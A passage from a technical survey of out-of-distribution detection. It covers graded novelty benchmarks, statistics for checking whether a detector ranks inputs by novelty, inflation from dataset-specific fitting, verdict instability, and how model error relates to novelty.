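θ* = θ + s · θ_add

At s = 0 the generator produces an ordinary dog, and as s rises the snow gets deeper. The first quarter of the generation process sets the layout, and the add-on is inactive during it, so the dog mostly stays in the same place. The published benchmark covers 100 ImageNet classes and 14 changes, including snow, fog, cartoon and tattoo style, at five strengths. Counting the unchanged versions, it contains 192,168 pictures.

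For each picture, Dünkel and colleagues recorded the failure point, which is the smallest shift strength s at which a classifier misclassifies it. Failures built up gradually with snow, but many occurred suddenly at s = 1.5 with the cartoon style, perhaps because ImageNet has a class called "comic book". The ranking of classifiers could also change with strength. In the painting style, one vision transformer did better than its rivals at low strengths and worse at high ones.

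These experiments measured the accuracy of classifiers, not the order of novelty scores, but the same series of pictures would suit a ranking test well. Strong changes can destroy the object, so the team filters out pictures that no longer show the right class. The filter's flaws would carry over to a ranking test. It partly measures how similar a picture is to its unchanged version, so it may also remove some legitimate large changes. It also misses some failures. In a user study, about 1% of the pictures that passed the filter didn't show the right class.

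The other problem is that the starting picture is also generated. An ImageNet classifier correctly classified 68% of the generator's ordinary pictures, and 74% after Dünkel and colleagues trained the generator to imitate ImageNet's version of each class. The improvement suggests that the first set differed from ImageNet even before snow was added. A ranking test should therefore compare generated pictures only with other generated pictures, starting from s = 0.

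### Language models with a known training set

For text, researchers can control exactly how far a test input is from the training data if they control all of that data. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch on an artificial language of 26 letters. The models learned to apply two operations to short strings and to write out the intermediate steps. "Rotate" replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, and "shift" moves the first letter to the end. Applying rotate and then shift to ABCD gives NOPQ and then OPQN.

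They tested four levels of novelty. The distances in the table measure how much editing it would take to correct the model's full output.

| Level | Example of training tasks | Test task | Completely correct | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | Rotate twice | Rotate twice | 100% | 0 |
| New combination | Every pair except shift twice | Shift twice | 0.01% | 0.13 |
| Partly new operations | Rotate twice | One rotate, one shift | 0% | 0.17 |
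| Entirely new operations | Rotate twice | Shift twice | 0% | 0.30 |

"Shift twice" is the test task at two levels. It is a new combination for a model trained on shifting and an entirely new operation for a model that wasn't. Unlike photograph benchmarks, which give one model different inputs, this design can give the same input to models with different training, so the test task itself is no harder at one level than at another.

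Edit distance can separate the three unfamiliar levels, but the share of completely correct outputs can't, because it is nearly zero for all of them.

Zhao and colleagues define the discrepancy between training and test data as the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of examples. This distance can't produce the order in the table, because it takes its maximum value of 1 whenever no test question ever appears in training, whether the questions combine known operations or use new ones. The order has to come from how many parts of each task are new.

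Even in this tiny language, how novel a task is depends on what one measures. Rotating then shifting gives the same result as shifting then rotating. Models trained on one order and tested on the other always gave the right answer but never the right intermediate steps, so the task was new to them only when judged by the steps.

Zhao and colleagues also varied the length of the strings and the amount of noise in the questions, and performance fell as either moved further from the training data. Most of the models they tested were small, and the artificial language leaves out most of what makes real text complicated. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how to build a graded test than about how well current large models reason.

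### When the training data are vast or secret

Zhao and colleagues found that a model quickly learned to handle a new operation when about 0.015% of the examples in a round of further training used it. Developers of large commercial models seldom publish their training data, so nobody outside the company can rule out such slight exposure or measure how far a test input is from the training data.

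Publishing the training data would solve only part of the problem. Finding the document closest to a test question among billions takes a lot of computation, and the closest in wording may not be the closest in meaning. A large enough corpus also contains something close to almost any test question, and often contains the benchmark itself.

Image benchmarks have a milder version of the same difficulty. Some of the classifiers that Galil and colleagues tested had been pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the source of the supposedly new classes, and this pretraining improved detection. Long and colleagues count CLIP's broad training data as an advantage when it acts as the referee, but the same data makes it hard to say what would be new to CLIP as a detector. Benchmarks for such models usually avoid this question by measuring distance from a list of known classes. That is reasonable for checking whether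 an input belongs to the task, but it does not show whether the model was trained on anything similar.

One way to deal with the training data directly is to create material that the model can't have seen. Zhao and colleagues checked that two existing models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, gave random answers to questions in an artificial language. They then trained the models further on part of the language and tested them on the rest. Performance fell as the test material got further from the new training data, as it had for models trained from scratch. The method controls only the distance from the new training data, so it works best for material with no useful resemblance to ordinary text.

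The other approach is to check for overlap with training data. *OODBench* (2026) contains about 40,000 yes-or-no questions for models that take both pictures and text, in two subsets called OOD-S and OOD-H. Ten leading models did poorly on it. *OODBench* reports negligible overlap in meaning between its data and the training corpora of open-source models when the datasets are compared as wholes. Such a comparison can miss individual near-copies, and it covers only models whose training data are public.

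The designs in this section make different trade-offs between control and realism:

| Design | What it controls | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Near and far datasets | Which datasets belong to each group | All pictures in a dataset are about equally novel |
| Datasets grouped by CLIP distance | How distance is measured | CLIP's distances reflect the differences that matter |
| IS-OOD | Meaning and appearance, measured for each picture | CLIP is a fair referee, and W separates the two cleanly |
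| Syn-IS | The same two, with equal numbers in every cell | Pictures match their prompts, and signs of generation don't affect the score |
| Levels from one model's confidence | Difficulty for that model and score | Nothing about novelty, so it can't test the same score's ranking |
| Corruption severity | The strength of one kind of damage | More damage means more novelty, for versions of the same picture |
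| Human recognition accuracy | Difficulty for people, across kinds of distortion | Pictures that are harder to recognise are more novel |
| Generated changes of adjustable strength | One realistic change at a time | The object survives, and the generator changes nothing else |
| Models trained on an artificial language | The training data and the test tasks | Counting new parts gives the right order, and the results carry over to real text |

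## Measuring whether a score ranks inputs correctly

To check a detector against a test set with ordered levels, researchers need a statistic that compares the detector's scores with the reference ordering. Common statistics can give different results for the same detector because some compare individual inputs and others compare only the average result for each level.

### Six pictures in three levels

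Suppose a detector gives two ID pictures scores of 1 and 2, and gives six OOD pictures the scores below. Level 3 is the furthest from the training data.

| Level | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 6 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 4, 7 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 5, 8 | 6.5 |

The AUROC for each level compares the pictures at that level with the ID pictures. Every OOD picture here scores above 2, so the AUROC is 1 at all three levels.

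Concordance is the share of pairs that the detector puts in the same order as the reference ordering. Two pictures at the same level have no reference order, so only pairs from different levels count. The six pictures make 12 such pairs, and the detector gets three wrong. It ranks the level 1 picture that scored 6 above the pictures that scored 4 and 5, and the level 2 picture that scored 7 above the picture that scored 5. The concordance is 9/12 = 0.75, and guessing would give 0.5. With only two levels, concordance is the AUROC with the nearer level treated as the ID data, so any software that computes AUROC can compute it.

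Kendall's rank correlation, τ, subtracts the wrong pairs from the correct ones and divides by their total, which gives (9 − 3)/12 = 0.5. In this simple form it equals twice the concordance minus 1, so reporting both adds nothing. Software often computes a variant, τ-b, which treats ties differently:

τ-b = (correct − wrong) / √((N − T₁)(N − T₂))

N is the number of all pairs, T₁ is the number that share a level, and T₂ is the number that share a score. In this example, τ-b is 6/√(12 × 15) ≈ 0.45. A perfect ranking of the three levels would get only 0.89, because τ-b reaches 1 only if all pictures at a level have the same score. Pictures within a level usually differ in novelty, so concordance suits coarse levels better.

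Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, replaces the scores and the levels with ranks and computes an ordinary correlation between the two lists. For the six pictures it is 0.48. Without ties the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of inputs and d is the gap between an input's rank by score and its rank in the reference ordering. Squaring the gaps makes one badly misplaced input cost more than several slightly misplaced ones. Suppose four inputs should rank 1, 2, 3, 4. The rankings 2, 1, 4, 3 and 2, 3, 1, 4 both get two of the six pairs wrong, so τ is 0.33 for both, but ρ is 0.6 for 2, 1, 4, 3 and 0.4 for 2, 3, 1, 4.

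Concordance, τ and ρ measure how well a score ranks individual inputs only if researchers compute them from individual scores. Both τ and ρ are 1 when computed from the level averages of 4.5, 5.5 and 6.5, even though a quarter of the pairs of inputs are in the wrong order. Readers therefore need to know whether a reported rank correlation near 1 was computed from individual scores or from averages.

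Kendall's τ also gives every observation equal weight, which *Towards Unsupervised Validation of Anomaly-Detection Models* (2024) criticises as a poor fit for comparing detectors. It proposes a weighted version that compares groups of ranks instead of exact positions. A team that can review only 50 inputs a day could use a simpler measure, such as the share of the 50 highest-scoring inputs that come from the highest levels.

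### When every level is easy to detect

An AUROC measured against ID data stops being informative once it reaches 1. If the level 1 and level 3 pictures in the example swapped scores, all three AUROCs would still be 1, but the concordance would fall from 0.75 to 0.25.

A real detector can separate normal inputs from abnormal ones and still rank some of the abnormal ones in the wrong order. *Are Anomaly Scores Telling the Whole Story?* (Cao, Trinh and colleagues, 2024) tested anomaly detectors, which learn only from normal examples, on data with several levels of severity. Ranking inputs by severity poses the same problem as ranking them by novelty, though the two are different properties. One of the test sets contains 500 pictures of healthy skin, 652 of benign lesions, 327 of precancerous lesions and 500 of cancers. The detector PatchCore separated healthy skin from lesions with an AUROC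 of 1.00, but its concordance was 0.77.

Even PatchCore's concordance of 0.77 overstates how well it ranks lesions by degree. Cao and colleagues count pairs of a healthy picture and a lesion as well as pairs of lesions, and the healthy-lesion pairs make up just over half of the total. PatchCore ranked essentially all of the healthy-lesion pairs correctly, which implies a concordance of only about 0.52 among the lesions. Another detector, RRD, had a slightly lower AUROC of 0.995, but the same calculation gives it a concordance of about 0.65 among the lesions. To measure ranking by degree, researchers should leave the ID inputs out of the concordance and report the AUROC separately.

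AUROC and concordance can also favour different detectors when their values are well below the maximum. In another test set, the normal class is one breed of dog, and the levels are other dogs, cats, birds and flowers. The detector IGD had an AUROC of 0.95, and RRD had 0.82. Their published results imply a concordance among the OOD pictures alone of about 0.59 for IGD and 0.76 for RRD. Across all 14 detectors and six datasets, Cao and colleagues found that AUROC and concordance put the detectors in nearly the same order (ρ = 0.97). Part of that agreement is automatic, because their concordance includes every pair that the AUROC uses.

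Ties also complicate comparisons between detectors. Cao and colleagues asked several multimodal language models to score each picture from 0 to 100. On the dog data, GPT-4o mini and a conventional detector, Skip-GAN, both had a concordance of 0.80, but τ-b was 0.74 for GPT-4o mini and 0.54 for Skip-GAN. Without ties, a concordance of 0.80 would give a τ-b of 0.54 on this dataset, so the difference must come from GPT-4o mini giving some pictures the same score. The study's concordance formula counts a tie between pictures from different levels as an error. Giving ties half credit, as AUROC usually does, is fairer to a detector with a coarse scale.

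AUROC also becomes compressed before it reaches 1. If ID and OOD scores follow bell curves of equal width, the distance between their centres, in standard deviations, is

d′ = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. Raising the AUROC from 0.50 to 0.52 moves the centres apart by 0.07 standard deviations, while raising it from 0.97 to 0.99 moves them apart by 0.63.

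Under the same assumption, each level's AUROC only weakly constrains the order of individual inputs. If level 1 has an AUROC of 0.70 and level 2 has 0.80, a random level 2 input scores above a random level 1 input only 62% of the time.

### Level correlation and sensitivity

Long and colleagues use two statistics to describe how the AUROC changes across the levels of IS-OOD, their benchmark with separate levels for meaning and appearance. Write xᵢ for the AUROC at level i, x̄ for the average AUROC, n for the number of levels and m = (n + 1)/2 for the middle level. Then

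correlation = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(i − m) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(i − m)²)

sensitivity = |Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(i − m) / Σ(i − m)²|

The correlation measures how closely the AUROCs follow a straight line. The sensitivity is the absolute value of the best-fitting line's slope, in percentage points per level.

Suppose the AUROCs at levels 1 to 4 are 55%, 60%, 70% and 85%. The average AUROC is 67.5%, and the average level is 2.5. Multiplying each AUROC's deviation from its average by the matching level's deviation gives 18.75, 3.75, 1.25 and 26.25, which add up to 50. The squared level deviations add up to 5, so the sensitivity is 50/5 = 10 percentage points per level. The squared AUROC deviations add up to 525, so the correlation is 50/√(525 × 5) ≈ 0.98.

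A detector with AUROCs of 50.1, 50.2, 50.3 and 50.4 has a correlation of 1 and a sensitivity of 0.1. It hardly detects anything, so a high correlation alone doesn't show that a detector works well.

With real data, noise would probably hide such a small trend. Zheng, Lou and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *CaliPPer* when relating distance from the training data to the accuracy of models that predict which antibodies bind to which antigens. The correlations were weak for AUROC, with average absolute values between 0.28 and 0.58, which they attribute to how little AUROC varied between tests.

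High sensitivity isn't always good either, because a detector can increase its sensitivity by getting worse at the lowest level. If the first AUROC in the worked example fell from 55 to 45, the sensitivity would rise from 10 to 13. A detector can also have a sensitivity of 0 because its AUROC is 100 at every level. Its correlation is then undefined, because the formula divides zero by zero. Both detectors with a perfect AUROC in the earlier example would get these results, although only one ranked the far inputs above the near ones.

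The published values for real pictures include these:

| Score | Sensitivity, meaning | Sensitivity, appearance | Correlation, meaning | Correlation, appearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-th neighbour (KNN) | 6.64 | 2.18 | 0.98 | −0.93 |
| Softmax confidence | 5.59 | 1.95 | 0.97 | −0.96 |
| ODIN | 5.26 | 0.46 | 0.97 | −0.63 |
| GradNorm | 1.27 | 0.56 | 0.91 | −0.49 |
| RankFeat | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.51 |

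GradNorm and KNN have similar correlations for meaning, but KNN's AUROC rises five times as fast. Long and colleagues consider a detector better if it is sensitive to meaning and insensitive to appearance. Of the eight scores they tested, KNN is the most sensitive to meaning, but also the most sensitive to appearance. ODIN is about four-fifths as sensitive to meaning as KNN and only about a fifth as sensitive to appearance, so it may be the better choice by their standard.

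None of these values measures how well a score ranks individual pictures. With a slope of 6.64 points per level, for example, KNN's AUROC might rise from 65 at one level to about 72 at the next. Under the bell-curve assumption, KNN would correctly order a random pair of pictures, one from each level, only about 58% of the time.

The slope also depends on the measure used at each level. Long and colleagues repeated the analysis with the area under the precision-recall curve, which, unlike AUROC, depends on the number of pictures in each group. For all eight scores, this area rose by seven to ten points per level as appearance became less familiar. They attribute such differences to group size and advise against drawing conclusions from them.

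### Nearest neighbours judging nearest neighbours

Part of KNN's lead may come from how Long and colleagues set the levels, because their method also relies on neighbour distances. The levels and the score use different networks, but a picture that resembled a small cluster of unusual training images would count as familiar under both.

Other results from the same benchmark put KNN's lead in doubt. The table shows sensitivity to meaning for real pictures and for the generated pictures of Syn-IS. ASH deletes most of a picture's activations before computing the logits.

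| Score | Real, AUROC | Real, FPR@95 | Generated, AUROC | Generated, FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KNN | 6.64 | 6.68 | 3.30 | 6.79 |
| ASH | 5.56 | 7.75 | 3.52 | 8.12 |
| ODIN | 5.26 | 6.79 | 2.71 | 7.96 |
| Softmax confidence | 5.59 | 6.01 | 2.33 | 4.36 |
| GradNorm | 1.27 | 0.52 | 2.85 | 2.24 |

KNN leads in only one of the four columns, and it would probably lead in more if the shared use of distances gave it a large advantage. The Mahalanobis score also measures distance, but its sensitivity is only 3.50 in the first column, so the levels don't favour every distance-based score. It's still plausible that KNN has an advantage, but these results can't establish it. GradNorm's position is even less stable. It is far less sensitive than softmax confidence on real pictures but more sensitive on generated ones when measured by AUROC.

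A direct test would set the levels without using neighbours, for example by distance to the nearest class average, and check whether KNN still came first. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier ran a milder check on their own ordering of datasets. The order barely changed when they left out any one of their four distances (ρ of at least 0.85), but all four use CLIP.

### One type of shift at a time

A score can seem to rank inputs correctly by meaning when it responds only to their appearance. Suppose the near level contains nine photographs and one drawing, and the far level contains one photograph and nine drawings. A score gives 1 to every photograph and 2 to every drawing, whatever they show. Of the 100 near-far pairs, it ranks 81 correctly and 1 incorrectly, and ties on 18. With half credit for ties, the concordance is 0.90. Among photographs alone, or drawings alone, every pair ties, so the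 concordance is 0.5.

Researchers can avoid this by computing concordance within each style and then averaging. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) takes a similar approach to ranking models by how much accuracy they lose on altered pictures. It uses a "granulated" version of Kendall's τ, which compares models that differ in only one setting, because large differences in architecture can dominate a single correlation across all models.

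Reporting results separately for each type of shift also shows developers where a detector fails. A detector with a concordance of 0.95 for blur and 0.55 for new classes averages 0.75, but that average is useful in few applications.

Combining shifts is still a useful second test, because shifts will occur together in deployment. When Cao and colleagues added noise to the skin pictures, RRD's concordance fell from 0.82 to 0.48. The detector may have treated the noise as an abnormality.

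The result also depends on what the levels measure. On photographs of industrial parts, the same scores from a detector named PNI had a concordance of 0.79 when the levels followed the economic harm of each defect, and 0.89 when they followed its area. The difference would matter for a defect that is small but costly, such as a small break in an electrical wire.

### Resampling whole classes

Pictures of the same class tend to get similar scores, so a thousand pictures from ten classes provide much less evidence than a thousand pictures from a thousand classes. For a simple average, statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent pictures by dividing the total by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of pictures per class and r is the correlation between the scores of two pictures from the same class. With 100 pictures per class and r = 0.3, the divisor is 30.7, so the thousand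 pictures provide about as much evidence as 33 independent ones.

An error range that treats every picture as independent will therefore be far too narrow. Resampling whole classes gives a more honest one:

1. At each level, draw as many classes as the level contains, at random and with replacement.
2. Include all the pictures from each class drawn, twice if the class came up twice.
3. Recompute the concordance.
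4. Repeat a thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

For blurred or brightened photographs, the unit to resample is the original photograph together with all its altered versions.

Resampling cannot help if a level contains only one class. In the dog data, level 2 is all cats, level 3 all birds and level 4 all flowers. Every resample would contain the same three categories, so the results support a claim about cats, birds and flowers but not about other animals or plants at the same levels.

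The number of datasets matters in the same way when researchers compare detectors. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier rank the detectors within each block, a combination of one OOD dataset and one training setup. They then use a Friedman test to check whether the average ranks differ by more than chance would explain. Finally, they test pairs of detectors and report the group that they can't distinguish from the best, which often reflects the evidence better than naming a single winner.

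### Fits that recognise the dataset

A detector can also pass a test by learning which dataset a picture came from. Many detectors use some OOD examples to choose settings or combine several scores, and their developers usually check the result on other pictures from the same OOD datasets. That check reveals whether the detector has memorised individual pictures, but not whether it has learned to recognise something the pictures in a dataset share, such as house numbers.

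In *Dataset identity, not novelty* (October 2026), Lee and Kang measured the size of this problem by comparing two protocols. They split the ID pictures into halves A and B, and each OOD dataset in two.

- **Within protocol:** fit the detector on A and half of one OOD dataset, then measure its AUROC on B and the other half of that dataset.
- **Hold-out protocol:** fit the detector on A and half of every other OOD dataset, then measure its AUROC on exactly the same pictures as before.

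The inflation is this difference averaged over the datasets. The baseline score needs no OOD data. It is the log of an input's distance to the nearest class minus the log of the variance of its distances to all the classes. The table gives AUROCs as percentages, averaged over six networks for CIFAR-100 and 11 for ImageNet.

| Fit | CIFAR-100, reported | CIFAR-100, unseen dataset | ImageNet, reported | ImageNet, unseen dataset |
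|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fitting | 80.8 | 80.8 | 89.1 | 89.1 |
| Linear fit on 13 summary scores | 85.2 | 80.4 | 92.1 | 90.2 |
| Linear fit on the features | 94.5 | 74.7 | 98.9 | 91.7 |

On CIFAR-100, the linear fit on the features appears to beat the score with no fitting by almost 14 points, but on an unseen dataset it does six points worse. At the usual threshold, it accepts 26% of OOD pictures as ID under the within protocol, but 80% on an unseen dataset. On ImageNet the fit does help, but only by about a quarter of the reported gain.

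The number of parameters wasn't the main cause of the inflation. On ImageNet, Lee and Kang kept the 13 summary scores as the input and increased the number of fitted parameters from 13 to about 540,000, but the inflation rose only from 1.9 to 3.6 points.

The kind of information mattered much more. The same linear detector was fitted to two versions of each picture's list of distances to all the classes. The original version shows which distance belongs to which class. The sorted version removes that information by ordering the same numbers from smallest to largest. On CIFAR-100, the inflation was 16.8 points with the original list and 6.8 with the sorted one. If house numbers tend to fall near the class "telephone", for example, a detector fitted to the original list can use closeness to telephones as a sign that an input is OOD. That works for house numbers but may be useless or harmful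 for textures.

A formula describes the effect for linear fits. Let Δ be the displacement from the average ID feature vector to the average for the OOD dataset being tested, and θ the angle between Δ and the average displacement of the other OOD datasets. Measured as d′ instead of AUROC,

inflation = ‖Δ‖ (1 − cos θ),

where the length and the angle take account of how the features vary. If the test dataset lies in the same direction as the others, θ is 0 and there is no inflation. With a displacement of length 2 at 60 degrees, the inflation is 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1. Across 274 combinations of features and ImageNet networks, the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the measured inflation. Developers can compute the formula from the fitting data, although they need several OOD datasets to do so.

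Fitting on more varied data reduced the inflation but did not remove it. With the original list of distances on CIFAR-100, the inflation fell from 25.9 points when fitting used one other OOD dataset to 16.8 points when it used five. Choosing a single constant on the benchmark's usual validation dataset caused no measurable inflation, so the common practice of tuning one setting this way seems safe.

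Lee and Kang tested binary detection, but detectors trained on labelled levels, such as near and far, can take the same shortcut. If each level contains only one dataset, such a detector could have a concordance close to 1 on new pictures from those datasets, even if it ranked every other pair of datasets at random.

A fair test would keep at least one whole dataset from each level out of training, so every level needs two or more datasets. With the OpenOOD groups for CIFAR-100, developers could train on Tiny ImageNet and three of the far datasets, then check how often pictures from the remaining far dataset score above those from CIFAR-10. They could repeat this for all eight ways of holding out one near and one far dataset. For levels made by corruption, they could train on blur and noise and test on fog. For IS-OOD, whose levels come from one large collection, developers should at least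 ensure that no class appears in both training and test data.

### Would another training sample change the verdict?

A concordance measured on one trained detector doesn't show whether the detector would rank inputs similarly if it were trained on a different sample of data. The detector estimates the average of each class from a finite number of examples, and other examples would have given slightly different averages and scores.

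Lee and Kang (2026) studied this in September, in *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling*. They took a simple detector that scores an input mainly by its distance to the nearest class average. Then they redrew the examples of each class 200 times, with replacement, and recomputed the score. They define verdict instability, T, as the standard deviation of the 200 results. Leaving out a correction that is zero for most inputs, it is approximately

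T(x) ≈ σ(u) / √n,

where n is the number of examples in the nearest class, u is the direction from that class's average to the input, and σ(u) is the spread of the class in that direction. Only movement of the average towards or away from the input changes the distance much. A small sideways movement leaves it almost unchanged.

For example, a class of 100 feature vectors might have a standard deviation of 3 horizontally and 1 vertically. An input directly to the right of the class average has an instability of 3/10 = 0.3, and one directly above it has 1/10 = 0.1, however far away they are. With 400 vectors, both values would halve.

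The full formula, which has no fitted parameters, explained between 82% and 97% of the variation in measured instability across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and a set of skin-lesion images. The count mattered most for the lesions, where classes had between 80 and 4,693 examples. Replacing each count with the average reduced the variation explained from 92% to 28%.

Instability becomes useful when compared with an input's distance from the threshold. If the score is s and the threshold is t, the probability that another sample would reverse the verdict is approximately

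P(flip) ≈ Φ(−|s − t| / T),

where Φ is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of a value. A score one instability unit from the threshold flips about 16% of the time, and one that is two units away flips about 2.3% of the time. In the example with 100 feature vectors, let the threshold be 3.5. An input 4 units to the right of the average is 0.5/0.3 ≈ 1.7 units past the threshold and flips about 5% of the time. An input 4 units above the average is 5 units past it and practically never flips, although its novelty score is the same.

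A larger distance therefore usually means a more certain verdict, because a very distant input is far above the threshold and tends to have a lower T. Members of a class differ from its average mostly in the directions in which the class varies widely. The displacement of an unrelated picture is spread over many directions, and the class varies little in most of them.

Lee and Kang compared 11 common scores with how unstable their detector's verdicts were on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Nine had what they call the wrong sign, meaning inputs with higher scores had more stable verdicts. These included KNN, Mahalanobis, energy and softmax confidence. On CIFAR-100 the rank correlation was −0.48 for KNN and −0.18 for softmax. The two exceptions measure local spread instead of distance. One of them, the spread of an input's distances to members of its nearest class, had a correlation of +0.70.

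A negative correlation between a novelty score and the instability of verdicts is a problem only when the score is used to measure doubt about the verdict, not when it is used to rank inputs by distance. Suppose a team wants to withhold the least reproducible verdicts and withholds those for the inputs with the highest Mahalanobis scores. The verdicts it keeps will be less stable on average than if it had withheld inputs at random. Over a range of withholding rates up to one half, their average instability was higher by a mean of 3.9% on CIFAR-100 and 13.1% on the skin lesions.

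The pattern has exceptions. In the lesion data, the scores based on logits partly reflected how common each class was, and withholding verdicts by energy made the remaining ones more stable than withholding at random did. When Lee and Kang replaced their encoder with a ResNet-50, the correlations for KNN and Mahalanobis on ImageNet were almost exactly zero. They also compared all 11 scores with the instability of one simple detector, so the results don't show how unstable each score is. A stable verdict can also be wrong, for instance when feature collapse puts a keyboard's features in the middle of the cats' features.

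The same reasoning applies to the order of two inputs. If their nearest classes differ, their scores are 5.0 and 5.3, and each has an instability of 0.1, the difference between the scores has a standard deviation of √(0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.14. Another training sample would then reverse their order about 1.7% of the time. If the scores were 5.0 and 5.1, it would reverse their order about 24% of the time. A test could report how many correctly ordered pairs are this likely to reverse, which a single concordance doesn't measure.

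## Relating novelty to expected error and choosing a response

A score that correctly ranks inputs by their distance from the training data may still be bad at ranking them by how likely the model is to be wrong or how large its error will be. The error depends on whether the correct answer changes over that distance, and on whether the model's answer changes in the same way.

*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small network trained on the function x² for inputs between −3 and 3. The network is built from ReLU units, so its output consists of straight pieces, and beyond the training data it extends the last piece. Near x = 3 the slope is about 6, so the network continues roughly along the line 6x − 9. The same kind of network trained on |x| would have continued correctly, because |x| is itself made of straight pieces.

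| Input | x² | Network's answer | Error for x² | Error for \|x\| |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 15 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 25 | 21 | 4 | 0 |
| 6 | 36 | 27 | 9 | 0 |

Each of the three inputs is the same distance from the training data in both tasks. Distance ranks their errors perfectly for x² but doesn't help predict them for |x|.

Rocha and colleagues also describe a case in which distance can rank queries wrongly by risk. Their data followed a radial chirp, a wave whose frequency changes with distance from a centre. Distance-based estimators rated a set of distant queries as the most uncertain, even though a model that recovered the exact rule could determine the answers to 56.3% of the distant queries from the training data alone. The high uncertainty ratings were justified for ensembles of ordinary networks, which got the same queries wrong with high confidence. The risk of error at a given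 distance in a fixed space therefore depends on the model.

### Easy to detect, or harmful?

In *CURE-OOD*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) used CT scans of 2,366 patients with head and neck cancer to predict four outcomes: overall survival, and survival without the cancer returning locally, regionally or at a distance. They split the scans by four scanner settings (pixel spacing, exposure time, slice thickness and tube current) and trained a separate model for each of the 16 combinations of outcome and setting. They then tested each model on 100 scans made with familiar settings and 100 made with unfamiliar ones.

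They measured harm by the fall in the C-index, the share of comparable patient pairs that the model puts in the right order of risk, and detectability by AUROC. Their own detector, HazardDev, adds up the differences between a patient's predicted hazards and the training average. A hazard is the probability that the event happens in a given period if it hasn't happened before.

| Outcome and scanner setting | AUROC of HazardDev | Fall in C-index |
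|---|---|---|
| Local recurrence, exposure time | 0.646 | 0.046 |
| Distant recurrence, exposure time | 0.646 | 0.299 |
| Overall survival, pixel spacing | 0.604 | 0.049 |
| Regional recurrence, slice thickness | 0.523 | 0.163 |

Two shifts that were equally easy to detect differed more than sixfold in the harm they did, and one of the hardest to detect did a lot of harm. Across all 16 combinations, the Spearman correlation between detectability and harm was 0.05. The Pearson correlation was 0.26, but without the distant-recurrence result in the table it would be about −0.08.

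This is decent evidence against assuming a link, but weaker evidence that no link exists. The AUROCs ranged only from 0.52 to 0.65, and with 100 scans in each group, an AUROC has a standard error of about 0.04. The C-index is noisy too, because only 134 of the 2,366 patients had a regional recurrence, so a test set of 100 would contain about six. HazardDev is also an odd measure of novelty. It keeps the signs of the differences, so a strange scan gets a low score if it leads the model to predict an unusually low risk.

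### Outputs that drift towards a constant

Neural networks have a reputation for behaving erratically on unfamiliar inputs. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a more regular pattern. As inputs become less familiar, a network's outputs often drift towards the optimal constant solution, the single answer that would minimise the training loss if the network had to ignore its input:

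f* = the constant f that minimises (1/N) Σᵢ L(f, yᵢ),

where L is the loss and yᵢ are the N training labels. For a classifier trained in the usual way, f* gives each class its share of the training data. A classifier trained on equal numbers of cats, dogs and horses would drift towards one third for each. With a squared-error loss, f* is the average label.

Kang and colleagues saw this drift on eight datasets, including corrupted photographs, sketches, skin lesions and product reviews. They measured the size of each shift by training a simple classifier to tell the test data from the training data. The better this classifier did, the closer the main network's outputs were to the constant.

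Their explanation is that a trained layer responds strongly only to certain directions in its input. Unfamiliar inputs fall partly outside those directions, so the signal shrinks as it passes through later layers. The output then depends mostly on the network's biases, the fixed numbers each layer adds regardless of the input. When they set the signal in a late layer to zero, the remaining output closely matched the optimal constant.

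If a network behaves this way, its average error should rise with novelty and then level off. With ten equally common classes, a blind guess is wrong 90% of the time, and moving a photograph of a known class further from the training data can't make the guess much worse. Inputs on this plateau can therefore carry nearly the same risk even if their novelty differs greatly. Risk can also vary widely among equally novel inputs. For example, if a network that estimates ages from photographs falls back to an average age of 33, it will be one year off for an unrecognisable 34-year-old and 40 years off for an unrecognisable 73-year-old.

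The drift is an average tendency, so a classifier can still give a keyboard a 94% probability of being a cat. Kang and colleagues also report clear exceptions. Digits altered to fool a classifier moved its outputs away from the constant. An age estimator's outputs drifted towards the constant when the researchers blurred the faces, but away from it when they added speckled noise. It predicted higher ages for the speckled faces, perhaps because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. The evidence from product reviews is weaker, because the researchers kept only unfamiliar reviews that the network had misclassified, and misclassified inputs tend to get less confident predictions anyway.

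Rocha and colleagues later narrowed the claim. They accept the drift for classifiers, whose probabilities can't grow without limit, but not for every network that predicts a number. They trained a network on x² with GELU units, a smooth relative of ReLU common in language models. At x = 200 it returned about 1,100, far from both the correct 40,000 and any average of its training labels. They attribute the drift in other networks to bounded outputs, normalisation layers and high-dimensional inputs. Normalisation may matter least, since Kang and colleagues had found similar trends in image networks without it. Rocha and colleagues add that the drift may be the more dangerous failure in one respect, because people are less likely to suspect a plausible middling answer than an absurd one.

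Finetuning is the further training that turns a general language model into one that answers questions. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found that a finetuned model's answers to unfamiliar questions drift towards the answers in the unfamiliar finetuning examples, rather than the average of all the examples. In one multiple-choice experiment, the correct answers to the unfamiliar finetuning questions were half B and half C. As test questions became less familiar, the model's probabilities approached 50% each for B and C.

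In another experiment, they replaced the answers to unfamiliar finetuning questions with "I don't know". The model then gave that reply more often as questions became less familiar. When they used the same number of "I don't know" labels on randomly chosen questions instead, how often the model gave the reply didn't depend on familiarity. However, they measured unfamiliarity by how badly the original model answered a question, so they were grading questions by difficulty rather than by distance from the training text.

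### Fitting error to novelty

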